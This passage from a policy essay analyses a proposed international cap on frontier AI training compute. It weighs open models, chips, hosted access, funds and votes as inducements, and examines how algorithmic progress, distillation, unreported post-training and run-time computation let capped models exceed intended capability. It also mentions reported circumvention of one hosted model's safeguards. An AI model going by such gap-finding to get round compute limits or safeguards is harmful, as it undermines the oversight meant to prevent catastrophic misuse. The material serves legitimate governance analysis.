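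The difference between G and L would probably grow every year the cap stayed fixed, so this comparison depends on how long the agreement lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that most proposals plan for an eventual end because broad limits give up benefits. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when AI development could safely resume, and imagines the compute limit rising in steps. A developing state might accept a few years of weaker models more readily than an indefinite limit. Better algorithms and data could also improve the released models at the same amount of compute, unless the agreement's research restrictions slowed that progress.

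### Insurance against the end of open release

A treaty right has some value even while open models are plentiful, because companies may stop publishing them. Dennis and colleagues warn that open models may remain viable only while the market for advanced AI is competitive, and that rising development costs could reduce that competition. Companies seem to decide case by case. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as hosted models, although Alibaba publishes others in the same family. Meta, known for its open Llama models, offered Muse Spark only as a hosted model in April 2026, but it has not given up open releases altogether. Governments could also limit access. Beijing and Washington are both considering restrictions, and Homeland Security Newswire remarks that an institution able to spread open models can also ration them.

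This uncertainty makes the uncapped world less attractive. Suppose there is a one in four chance that open releases would end there, leaving only the older models worth 8. The expected value of G falls from 14 to 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 8 = 12.5. A government with a guaranteed right to models under the cap would then need R to exceed 4.5 instead of 6. Governments that rely on open models for public services might value the guarantee more than this average suggests, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose to fires on average.

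The agreement would have to guarantee releases for this to work, and the MIRI draft only permits them. If developers were equally likely to stop or continue publishing under the cap, the 2 that new models add would be worth only 1 on average, and a firm guarantee would restore the other 1. The guarantee cannot be worth more than the models it covers. It also doesn't reward joining, because if the parties must publish their models openly, a state outside the agreement gets the same guarantee without accepting the cap.

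Negotiators could make the guarantee start only after a certain number of states had ratified. Until then, states would have a reason to join, because each ratification would help bring about the releases. Kyoto's emission limits had a similar trigger, and Barrett reports that it did little to change behaviour. A government can always hope that enough others will ratify without it.

A recipient would also have to trust the frontier states to keep their promises. Dennis and colleagues expect scepticism, given that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. They add that a state that has planned around promised benefits can end up more vulnerable if the frontier states withdraw them. Frontier governments might be most tempted to break a promise of open models just when recipients needed it, because one of the likelier reasons to end open release is fear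 that the models have become dangerous. Recipients would still keep the models they had already downloaded.

### Whose consent matters

Some states could prevent an agreement from working by refusing to join. If such a state stays out, it gets G rather than L − P, because there may be no cap and no coalition to penalize it. Its choice therefore also determines whether there is a cap, so L matters to it directly.

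MIRI considers it vital to recruit the countries that hold very large numbers of advanced chips. It also expects the agreement to need countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control important parts of the supply chain. In Finke's example of why such states matter, a non-signatory acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, and the signatories might then want to leave the agreement to stay ahead of it. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to build.

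The states with the most power to block an agreement tend to have the least use for small open models. The Netherlands, for example, can afford the best hosted services and would care more about the agreement's effect on its chip-equipment industry. MIRI expects economic incentives and access to technology from the United States and China to persuade most countries with many chips to join, because those countries depend on trade with one or both.

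Open models may matter more to states in the middle, or to groups of smaller states. India has its own developers and a large public stock of chips, and has asked for wider access to AI. A single country with no chips could refuse without much effect, but a large group might withhold the cooperation the coalition needs to find hidden clusters, or make the agreement look like a deal between two powers at everyone else's expense. If the group could negotiate a guaranteed right to open models in return for its support, its members would have reason to value L. Each would still be tempted to leave signing to the others, so the group would need some penalty or members-only support to hold together.

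### Benefits the coalition can withhold

A coalition could publish a model's weights for everyone but reserve some of the help in using it for members. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications, along with technical assistance for poorer countries. Members might also get engineers to adapt a model to their languages, or security updates when someone finds a flaw. All of these count towards S. They would make the open model more useful to members than to outsiders, though states would then be joining mostly for the services.

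Members could also get new models before outsiders do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that the delay between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed systems time to prepare for attacks. A coalition could create such a delay by hosting each new model for members for six months before publishing it. If the model stayed useful for three years, members would have it to themselves for a sixth of that time. With the invented figures above, where new models add 2, the head start is worth about 0.3, which is small compared with a cost of 3. Outsiders might also get in early through a friendly member's account.

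The coalition's control of chips could do more, because a model is worth little to a state that cannot run it. MIRI argues that states without many advanced chips could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost. If outsiders can realise only a share a of the models' value, they get aL − P, where P now stands for the other penalties. The condition for joining becomes

(1 − a)L + S + P > C

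With L = 10, C = 3, S = 1 and no other penalty, a state is better off joining if the shortage of chips outside the agreement would deprive it of more than a fifth of the models' value.

How much the chip shortage would limit outsiders depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at 4 bits per weight it needs 1,400 GB of memory, more than the 1,280 GB in a cluster of 16 H100s, so a state cut off from new chips would struggle to offer it to many people. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B runs on a good laptop. A low cap favours small models that outsiders can run on hardware they already own, so the chip rules would restrict outsiders less. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would permit models the size of DeepSeek-V3. Those would be harder for outsiders to use at scale, since DeepSeek-V3 needs several H100s even when compressed.

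## How do open models compare with other inducements?

Besides open models, a coalition could offer its members AI chips and data centres, access to stronger models that it hosts, money, or votes on the agreement's rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would let receiving states choose from a similar list, because their needs differ. It also argues that the benefits must be generous enough to make the restrictions acceptable, but that a state that breaks the agreement shouldn't be able to leave with computing power or model weights. Open models fail the second condition because their weights are public, so the comparison with other inducements matters most on that point.

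### Chips and data centres

O'Keefe's coalition depends on its control of chips. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and the models that run on them. O'Keefe thinks the threat is credible because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also uses access to chips as an inducement, through an import certification scheme called the Secure Chips Agreement. A state that failed to qualify could fix the problem and reapply. Stockpiling chips would not protect it for long, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

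That last argument is somewhat weaker under a low compute cap. A company racing to train the largest model needs the newest chips, but the cap would end that race. A ministry that only wants to run gpt-oss-20B can use the same H100s until they wear out, so it would take years for a halt in sales to affect it.

Inspectors have to track chips, so a coalition that gives them out as a reward makes its own verification harder. The 160 H100s that a country of 20 million might need for a public service could reach the compute cap in about ten weeks if they were used for training at half of peak speed. A dozen such gifts would give inspectors a dozen more sites to monitor, many in countries that had no large cluster before.

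The Secure Chips Agreement would track each chip by a serial number in a shared registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip, and auditors would check a random sample. Later chips might be able to confirm their own location, limit how many other chips they connect to, or shut down on command. The coalition would therefore know more about a chip it had supplied than about one a government had bought through a smuggler.

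Sources disagree about how much smuggling there would be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that export controls encourage smuggling, but judges that leakage was small in the controls' first two years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warned that large-scale smuggling would continue if Washington removed most controls on countries other than China. If Carnegie is right, generous supplies to many members could leak to outsiders unless the registry worked from the start.

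The coalition could also keep the chips and let members use them remotely. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can expand, reduce or withdraw cloud access. They distinguish services that rent out bare machines from those that offer ready-made tools. Bare machines would suit a laboratory that wanted to adapt a model to its own language, while a service that only ran approved models would be easier to supervise. But a member that relied on either would again depend on a supplier that could cut off its access.

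Dennis and colleagues doubt that leading states will often want to buy chips for other governments. Wealthy states can make their own deals. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommended that the United States continue its partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the American lead in computing power. A low-income country has no comparable deal to offer and would need a subsidy.

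After open models, chips best meet the demand for self-determination, because their owner decides what to run. But the owner still depends on suppliers. According to Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control*, American companies supply most of the chips in India's public stock, and Sarvam AI trained its leading models with Nvidia's software on thousands of imported H100s. An analyst quoted in the article thinks the installed chips are fairly safe and that the greater risk is to future chips, updates and technical support.

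### Hosted access to stronger models

The MIRI draft allows earlier models to stay in use, so their owners could still host models trained far above the compute cap. A coalition could offer its members access to these hosted models at a reduced price. Members would get abilities that no new open model could match, and the owner would keep control of the weights and each account. For the coalition, this is the safest way to share a strong model.

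Subscription prices would matter to poorer members. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly subscription costs at least 20% of average annual income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less there, but customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could pay the difference, as donors do for vaccines, but so far they have spent little on this. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised less than $8 million in financing for countries to buy American AI technology.

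Countries that depend on hosted models can lose access to them if the provider's government orders it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

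The Commerce Department acted by letter under export-control law. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access, and it treated use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls the order Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

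The government worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards and gain the hacking abilities of Mythos, the less restricted model. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The foreign customers had been cut off for 18 days.

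Indian companies and government agencies had received access to Mythos earlier that month to test it for cybersecurity work, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. They lost it along with everyone else, though none of them had broken a rule. One executive complained that the withdrawal left an "immediate and dangerous asymmetry of defence", since other countries might keep tools that India had lost. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) quotes Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urging the government to make sure Indian organisations adopt smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese.

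The order also shows why a coalition might prefer hosting models to releasing their weights. The department could suspend Fable 5 within hours and restore it after negotiating new conditions. If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could have done nothing useful in response to the same discovery. Officials who take the danger seriously will see that the system worked, even if they think this alarm was exaggerated.

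The power to withdraw access, though, strengthens an inducement only if complying protects that access. Suppose a hosted service is worth 10 to a member, and inspectors catch half of all cheats, who then lose access. An honest member keeps the full 10 and a cheat can expect 5, so the incentive to comply is 5. If the supplier's government also cuts off one member in five for reasons unrelated to compliance, the honest member can expect 8 and the cheat 4. The incentive to comply falls to 4, and the offer is worth a fifth less to a state deciding whether to join.

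### Money, and the Montreal Protocol's fund

Money is the most flexible inducement, since a government can spend it on chips, teachers or roads. Dennis and colleagues describe several sources. Companies could promise a share of any exceptionally large profits in advance, governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. A compute cap would make the schemes that depend on profits less reliable, because it would stop AI companies from developing their most ambitious products, so fixed contributions would be safer for a state that accepted the cap.

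The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for a fund of this kind. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay its own limits by ten years. During that time it could raise its use to that level for basic domestic needs.

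This grace period cost developing countries almost nothing at first, yet China and India stayed out. Both expected to need refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, and Western companies owned the substitutes for CFCs. The rich countries could not ignore them, because at 0.3 kilograms per person the two could together have used about 600,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, roughly half of world production in 1986.

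In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000 and created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. Rich countries promised the fund $160 million for the three years from 1991, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The London amendments also stated that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on this money and on the transfer of technology. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, though the threat of trade restrictions also influenced their decisions.

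The extra $80 million came to about four cents for each person in the two countries. The fund made larger commitments in 1999, when it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production, in yearly instalments that depended on verified cuts. China stopped production in 2007 and India in 2008. After 2012, scientists detected new emissions of one CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. By then the instalments had ended, so the fund could no longer withhold one.

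The history of the Montreal Protocol suggests that non-frontier states may not accept a compute cap just because it would constrain them little now. China and India had ten years before their limits began, but they still held out for money and technology because they expected the limits to constrain them as they grew. India could reason the same way about training runs.

A similar fund for AI could cover the costs of the agreement itself, such as moving chips into declared buildings and installing cameras. To make open models useful, it would also have to pay for running them:

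- chips, or hours on a cloud service, and the electricity to run them
- engineers to maintain the system and people to test its answers
- recordings and texts in languages that the models handle badly
- internet connections and devices, since about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues

The basic service would be fairly cheap. The country of 20 million in the earlier example needs 160 H100s to run a model the size of gpt-oss-20B. If the chips last five years, they cost about $1 million a year. Electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $200,000, and twenty engineers at $50,000 each add $1 million. The total is $2.2 million a year, or about $220 million for countries with two billion people between them. If ten times as many people used the service at busy moments, the cost for those countries would rise to roughly $1.3 billion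 a year, not counting language data or rural internet connections.

The fund would pay only members and could stop paying any that broke the rules, though it could not recover money already spent. It would add little risk, because anyone who wanted to spend the money on chips would still have to buy them through the controlled market.

### A share in decisions

Votes cost no money, but they require the frontier states to give up some control, which may be why the MIRI draft offers so few. The coalition can easily withhold votes from non-members and suspend a member's votes after a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute already allows its members to suspend one that persistently breaks the rules. Suspension would matter most to states that had joined to gain a say in decisions.

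Giving states votes doesn't spread dangerous technology, but it could weaken the limits. A majority that saw little danger in AI might raise the compute cap or delay a decision in an emergency. Washington and Beijing could reduce this risk by keeping control of the thresholds and letting receiving states decide how to share the benefits, which is close to O'Keefe's advice that recipients should be "in the driver's seat" on benefit sharing.

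The Multilateral Fund works in a similar way. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. When they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so donors cannot outvote recipients. Such a committee would suit many of the questions an AI fund would face. Dennis and colleagues ask, for example, whether shares should be equal per state or per person, and whether the poorest countries should come first.

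A vote on how to spend the compensation would probably not satisfy states such as India that want a say over the cap itself. But it would give them more than the MIRI draft does, and the frontier states would find it harder to quietly cut promised benefits.

### The five inducements side by side

| Inducement | Who pays | Can the coalition withhold it from non-members? | Can it withdraw it after a violation? | Added risk | Main demand it meets |
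|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models trained under the cap | Developers, or governments at about $1 million a run | No | No | Nobody can recall a dangerous release | Self-determination |
| Chips and data centres | Recipients, or richer members through subsidies | Yes, apart from smuggling | New supplies only, unless it removes the chips | Recipients could use them for forbidden training | Growth and self-determination |
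| Hosted access to stronger models | Users, owners or subsidising governments | Mostly; outsiders can borrow accounts | Yes, within hours | Misuse, which the owner can watch for | Growth |
| Money | Richer members | Yes | Future instalments only | Small | Growth |
| A share in decisions | Frontier states, in lost control | Yes | Yes, by suspending votes | A looser cap or slower decisions | A voice in the rules |

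Open models have the weakest entries in the middle columns, so they would work best alongside one of the other four inducements. Money is the easiest to add because it brings little extra risk, whereas each extra chip would need inspecting.

### Leverage and coercion

A coalition can threaten to withdraw any benefit it is able to take away. Dennis and colleagues raise this risk of pressure on weaker states, and add that it looks like a danger to people who care about self-determination but may look like an advantage to people who care about foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment's recommendation that Washington use chips "to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states" reflects the second view.

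A coalition that supplies chips to a state could cut them off as a sanction for breaking the agreement, for example if inspectors found a hidden training run. It could also cut them off to coerce the state over something unrelated, such as a UN vote or the purchase of another country's aircraft. The same officials would control the supply in both cases, and a recipient could not be sure that in five years' time they would cut it off only for violations.

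Coercion could also undermine the cap. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* compares the June 2026 order with suppliers' refusals to provide technology to India after its 1974 nuclear test, and argues that each refusal eventually pushed India to develop its own. A state that feared losing access to hosted models would have a similar reason to train a large model at home, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

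Open weights largely remove the fear of losing access, because nobody can revoke them, but this also means the coalition can't withdraw them as a sanction. This is probably a modest loss, since a government willing to risk having its chips seized or bombed, as the MIRI draft allows, would hardly be deterred by the threat of losing a small language model.

The protection is incomplete, though, because a hospital with a downloaded model still needs working chips. If the coalition stopped selling them, the hospital could keep running the model until its machines failed. That would give it time to find another supplier, and Anthropic's foreign customers had no such time in June.

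Written rules could limit abuse of the coalition's power to withdraw benefits. The coalition could agree to suspend a member only after inspectors had reported a violation and a committee that included receiving states had voted, with several months' notice and an exemption for hospitals. The rules of the IAEA's fuel bank similarly set out in advance who may draw on it. Such rules would bind the coalition, but the June order came from a single government department acting under domestic law. One of Anthropic's customers has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its authority. Unless a court or Congress settles that question, other governments would find it hard to rely on an American promise of uninterrupted hosted access.

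## Does a model trained under the cap stay below the capability the cap guards against?

Models trained under the cap might stay below that capability for a few years, but not indefinitely unless developers stop finding better ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical cap. But kilotons measure the force of the explosion itself, whereas FLOP measure the computation used to train a model. Developers get more capability from the same amount of computation each year, so a fixed cap permits stronger and stronger models. Finke assumes a cap like MIRI's and concludes that it would not pause AI progress even if the parties set it below the compute that developers commonly use, because algorithms and training data would keep improving.

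### How much more the same compute buys each year

Researchers express these gains as effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the compute a developer used, multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a new method reaches a given test score with a third of the FLOP that the old one needed. A run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method then has an effective compute of 3×10^24, because a developer with the old method would have needed that much to match it. If methods improve g-fold each year, a run at the cap C is worth, after t years,

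C × g^t

measured in the methods of the year when the cap took effect.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20B with about as much compute as GPT-3, its large model of 2020, yet gpt-oss-20B does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Epoch AI compared several of OpenAI's models on this exam and estimated that compute efficiency improved 2 to 5 times a year. A cap of 10^24 operations agreed in 2020 would have allowed both gpt-oss-20B and GPT-3.

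Estimates of g vary widely. The threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at the first large training run, not post-training, which developers now rely on much more. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives this estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

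Ho used a different method the following year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that models that had never taken the same test could be compared. Ho and colleagues then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute. Meta had trained each family in several sizes with the same recipe, so compute should explain most of the differences within a family. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The best models had also gained about 0.297 units a year that extra compute did not explain. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. Estimates from the three families ranged from 1 to 50 times, and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest figures,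 which came from Llama 3.1.

Both estimates describe progress among leading models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly other developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each score level on an index of ten common tests, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

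*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates for individual score levels that range from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that so wide a spread shows the method to be unreliable. He also suspected that newer models score well partly because developers train them with the tests in mind. But he agreed that 3× a year is too low for catching up. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, took 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Shah expected that a year later a developer could match its score with about 3×10^23 FLOP, and the upper end of his 80% interval was 10^24, which is MIRI's cap. He therefore expected that within a year a model trained under the cap could match one that the cap would have forbidden.

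The table works through the formula for three rates, starting from a cap of 10^24.

| Gain per year | Time until effective compute grows 100-fold | Effective compute of a run at the cap after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 9×10^24 | 1.1×10^23 |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 3.6×10^25 | 2.8×10^22 |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 2.6×10^26 | 3.9×10^21 |

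The faster rates probably fit the first years of an agreement better, because sub-cap models would start well behind the best models from before the agreement, which their developers could study and copy. Once sub-cap models caught up, their developers would have no better models to copy, and progress should slow towards the lower rates.

### A fixed cap or a falling one

To stop models trained under the cap from getting stronger, the parties would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^24 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1×10^23 in two years. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess (with an 80% interval of 2 to 50), the cap would have to fall in that time to 10^22, the threshold below which the MIRI draft does not regulate developers.

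A falling cap would make the coalition's promised new models poor compensation for the states that accepted it, because it would hold those models at one level of ability indefinitely. Recipients already have open models from before the agreement that were trained with several times more compute, and the new ones might never match them. Recipients would still gain something, because developers could reach that fixed level with less compute each year, and a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and easier to run. A clinic with one laptop might value that, but a government that joined to keep up with richer countries would not.

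If the parties leave the cap unchanged, recipients and everyone else still get better models every year. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. The best models have improved by 0.55 units a year, but their developers were also using more compute, so a fixed cap would remove a little less than half of recent progress. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and models under the cap would take about three and a half years to improve by that much. By the paper's formula, a rise of 0.3 units triples the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. However, the estimated range for progress at constant compute is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

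A lower cap is also harder to verify. Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but would reach a cap of 1.1×10^23 in 81 days. To keep that time at two years, the coalition would have to cut the permitted cluster from sixteen chips to about two. Scher and colleagues expect that if progress continued at 3× a year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

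Negotiators could compromise by lowering the cap more slowly than methods improve. If methods improved threefold a year and the cap halved each year, recipients' effective compute would grow by half each year and increase tenfold in a little under six years. The parties would have to know g to set this rate. If they assumed g was 3 and it was actually 6, effective compute would triple each year. Inspectors might notice such an error. Scher and colleagues expect the draft's tests of models trained between the two thresholds to reveal progress made despite the rules.

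### Would methods keep improving under a cap?

All these rates come from years in which developers were also rapidly increasing their training compute, and a cap would end that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. These were the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In the paper's experiments, the gain from the transformer over an older design was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3×10^16. If gains like these need ever larger runs, a cap would also slow the algorithmic progress that could let models trained under it reach the capability it guards against.

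The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending the trend another five powers of ten, to 10^23. The annual gain at that size is 2.23×, so a 100-fold increase takes 5.7 years. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* summarises a similar finding by a University of Chicago team, that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could run such a test above 10^24 FLOP.

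Better data may matter more than better algorithms, and it depends less on large training runs. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out nearly six years later. If algorithms had become ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which is hard to believe because the two designs are rather similar. Epoch AI thinks most of the gain comes from training text that is cleaner, better chosen and often machine-written. It also notes that capabilities have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. A cap would therefore probably slow progress somewhat, but nobody has been able to measure progress in a field that has stopped scaling up.

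### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the original BERT model's abilities with only 3% of its training compute. FLOP counts usually cover only the smaller model and leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason, so their sixfold rate doesn't include savings from distillation.

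Many teacher models would be available for distillation under the MIRI draft because models from before the agreement stay in use. If DistilBERT's ratio of student to teacher training compute held for modern models, which is a large assumption, a student trained at the cap could come close to a teacher trained with 3×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with fewer resources but doesn't take them beyond those capabilities. The main danger is that an ability once limited to a hosted model, whose owner could refuse requests, would become available for download.

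A rule could count the teacher's training compute as part of the student's total. Any model that learned from DeepSeek-V3's answers would then start at 3×10^24 FLOP and exceed the cap before its own training began. Counting only the compute that the teacher spent writing the answers would be much too lenient, because producing a trillion tokens with Kimi K2 takes roughly 6×10^22 FLOP, at two operations per active weight per token, whereas Moonshot used about 3×10^24 to train it. The draft includes data generation among the methods that inspectors check against the approved list, so the coalition could instead leave distillation from above-cap models off that list. Inspectors would see the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but they would struggle to tell deliberate distillation from the machine-written text that now fills much of the web.

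### Training a model further after release

Once a developer publishes a model, others can train it further on their own data and with methods the developer never tried. Epoch AI lists an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Ho and Berg estimate that the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, gained the equivalent of roughly 10 times more training compute on science and mathematics tests.

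The MIRI draft limits each post-training run separately and doesn't require reports of runs below 10^22 FLOP. A group could therefore add 1% to the compute of a model trained at the cap without telling anyone, and the estimates above suggest that a small amount of well-chosen training can have a large effect. The coalition could instead count compute over a model's whole history, adding every later run to the original total. That would work for a developer under inspection but not for a released model, because inspectors never see the training done by people who download it.

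Negotiators would have to count outsiders' expected improvements to an open model against the cap before its release. If they expected outsiders to improve it by a factor of ten, they could limit the developer to 10^23 FLOP under a 10^24 FLOP cap. Hosted models wouldn't need this margin because their owners decide who can train them. The margin for open models would also have to cover post-training methods not yet discovered when the developer asked for permission, because those methods would improve models that were already public.

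### Spending more computation on each answer

Users can also improve results without changing the model, by letting it work longer on a question or by choosing the best of many attempts. The MIRI draft doesn't count this as training, and its definition of the methods behind frontier models leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change the weights. A week of training on 16 H100s reaches the threshold for monitoring, but the owner could spend the same week running a model on a single hard problem without having to report it.

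*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats run-time computation as a second way to scale up capability. Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, says that if it could make models dangerously capable, governments might have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. He adds that the amount needed might be so large that only clusters already under inspection could supply it. That would be less reassuring for tasks that take a few hours on a small machine than for the hardest tasks.

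A rule on run-time computation could limit the machines used to run models. Inspectors at declared sites could record how many operations go into each task and question unusually large ones. For small clusters, the coalition would have to estimate what a determined user might get out of a model and reduce the training it allows the developer accordingly. It could make that estimate by testing the model with a generous amount of run-time computation before allowing its release, though testers would still have to guess how much computation users could afford in later years.

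These gaps add to the effect of better methods. After two years of threefold annual progress, a run at the cap is equivalent to a run of 9×10^24 FLOP with the methods of the year the agreement began. If outside users then add a tenfold gain from reasoning training and longer run times, the model performs like one trained with 9×10^25 FLOP, ninety times the cap. The threefold rate covers only the first large training run, so adding the tenfold gain doesn't count reasoning training twice. The faster rates already include some post-training, so multiplying them by ten would exaggerate the result.

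### Lowering the cap too late

If the coalition discovers that the cap is too high, it can lower the cap at once. But the lower cap affects only later training runs, and people can keep using every open model released under the old one. With a hosted model, the owner or a government can still act after the mistake, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Barnett ranks the developments that could make AI impossible to restrain by how hard they would be for governments to reverse. He rates better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips as difficult. A government couldn't prove that it had deleted even an unreleased model, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and developers routinely save many copies during training. Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very probably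 fit on a cluster small enough to escape inspection, so controlling its use would mean monitoring much smaller machines.

The safety margin the parties need depends on how long they take to lower the cap after sub-cap models become dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at an effective compute of 10^26 and methods improve threefold a year. Sub-cap models would reach that level after 4.2 years. If the parties then took a year to notice and agree on a lower cap, developers could meanwhile release models with an effective compute of up to 3×10^26. To avoid this, the parties would have to act a year earlier, when sub-cap models were at a third of the dangerous level. If methods improved 16-fold a year, they would have to act at a sixteenth of that level. The margin is the yearly improvement factor, g, raised to the delay in years, and the parties know neither g nor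 the level at which models become dangerous.

Testing each model before release would shorten the delay. The draft allows such tests for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Barnett doubts that testers could recognise the point of no return, because AI tests often miss important abilities and nobody has established which results should cause alarm. He therefore recommends acting early, and a cap with a large margin is one way to do so.

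### Why MIRI chose a low number

MIRI says the threshold should allow the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. It thinks models trained with well over 10^24 FLOP have been safe so far, in the sense that they could not produce a superintelligence, but may be close to other dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving beginners substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

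Delay was another reason for a low cap. MIRI imagined that an agreement would take effect one or two years after publication, and Scher and colleagues chose their number with the methods of August 2025 in mind. Fourteen months later, in October 2026, a training run at the cap is already equivalent to about 3.6×10^24 FLOP with August 2025 methods if progress is threefold a year, or 8×10^24 if it is sixfold. Even the lower figure is slightly above the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues described as near the state of the art when they wrote. Much of the margin is therefore already gone, and no state has signed yet.

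MIRI calls its cap a gamble that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods known when the agreement begins. The monitored threshold is a second gamble, that 10^22 FLOP won't be enough even with illicit research. MIRI also accepts that violations will be harder to detect than under a higher cap, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would be much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000.

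One reader of the post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that much computation in 27 hours. Nobody could enforce a cap that low, so on this view governments should plan so that they don't need to.

### What the research ban would cost

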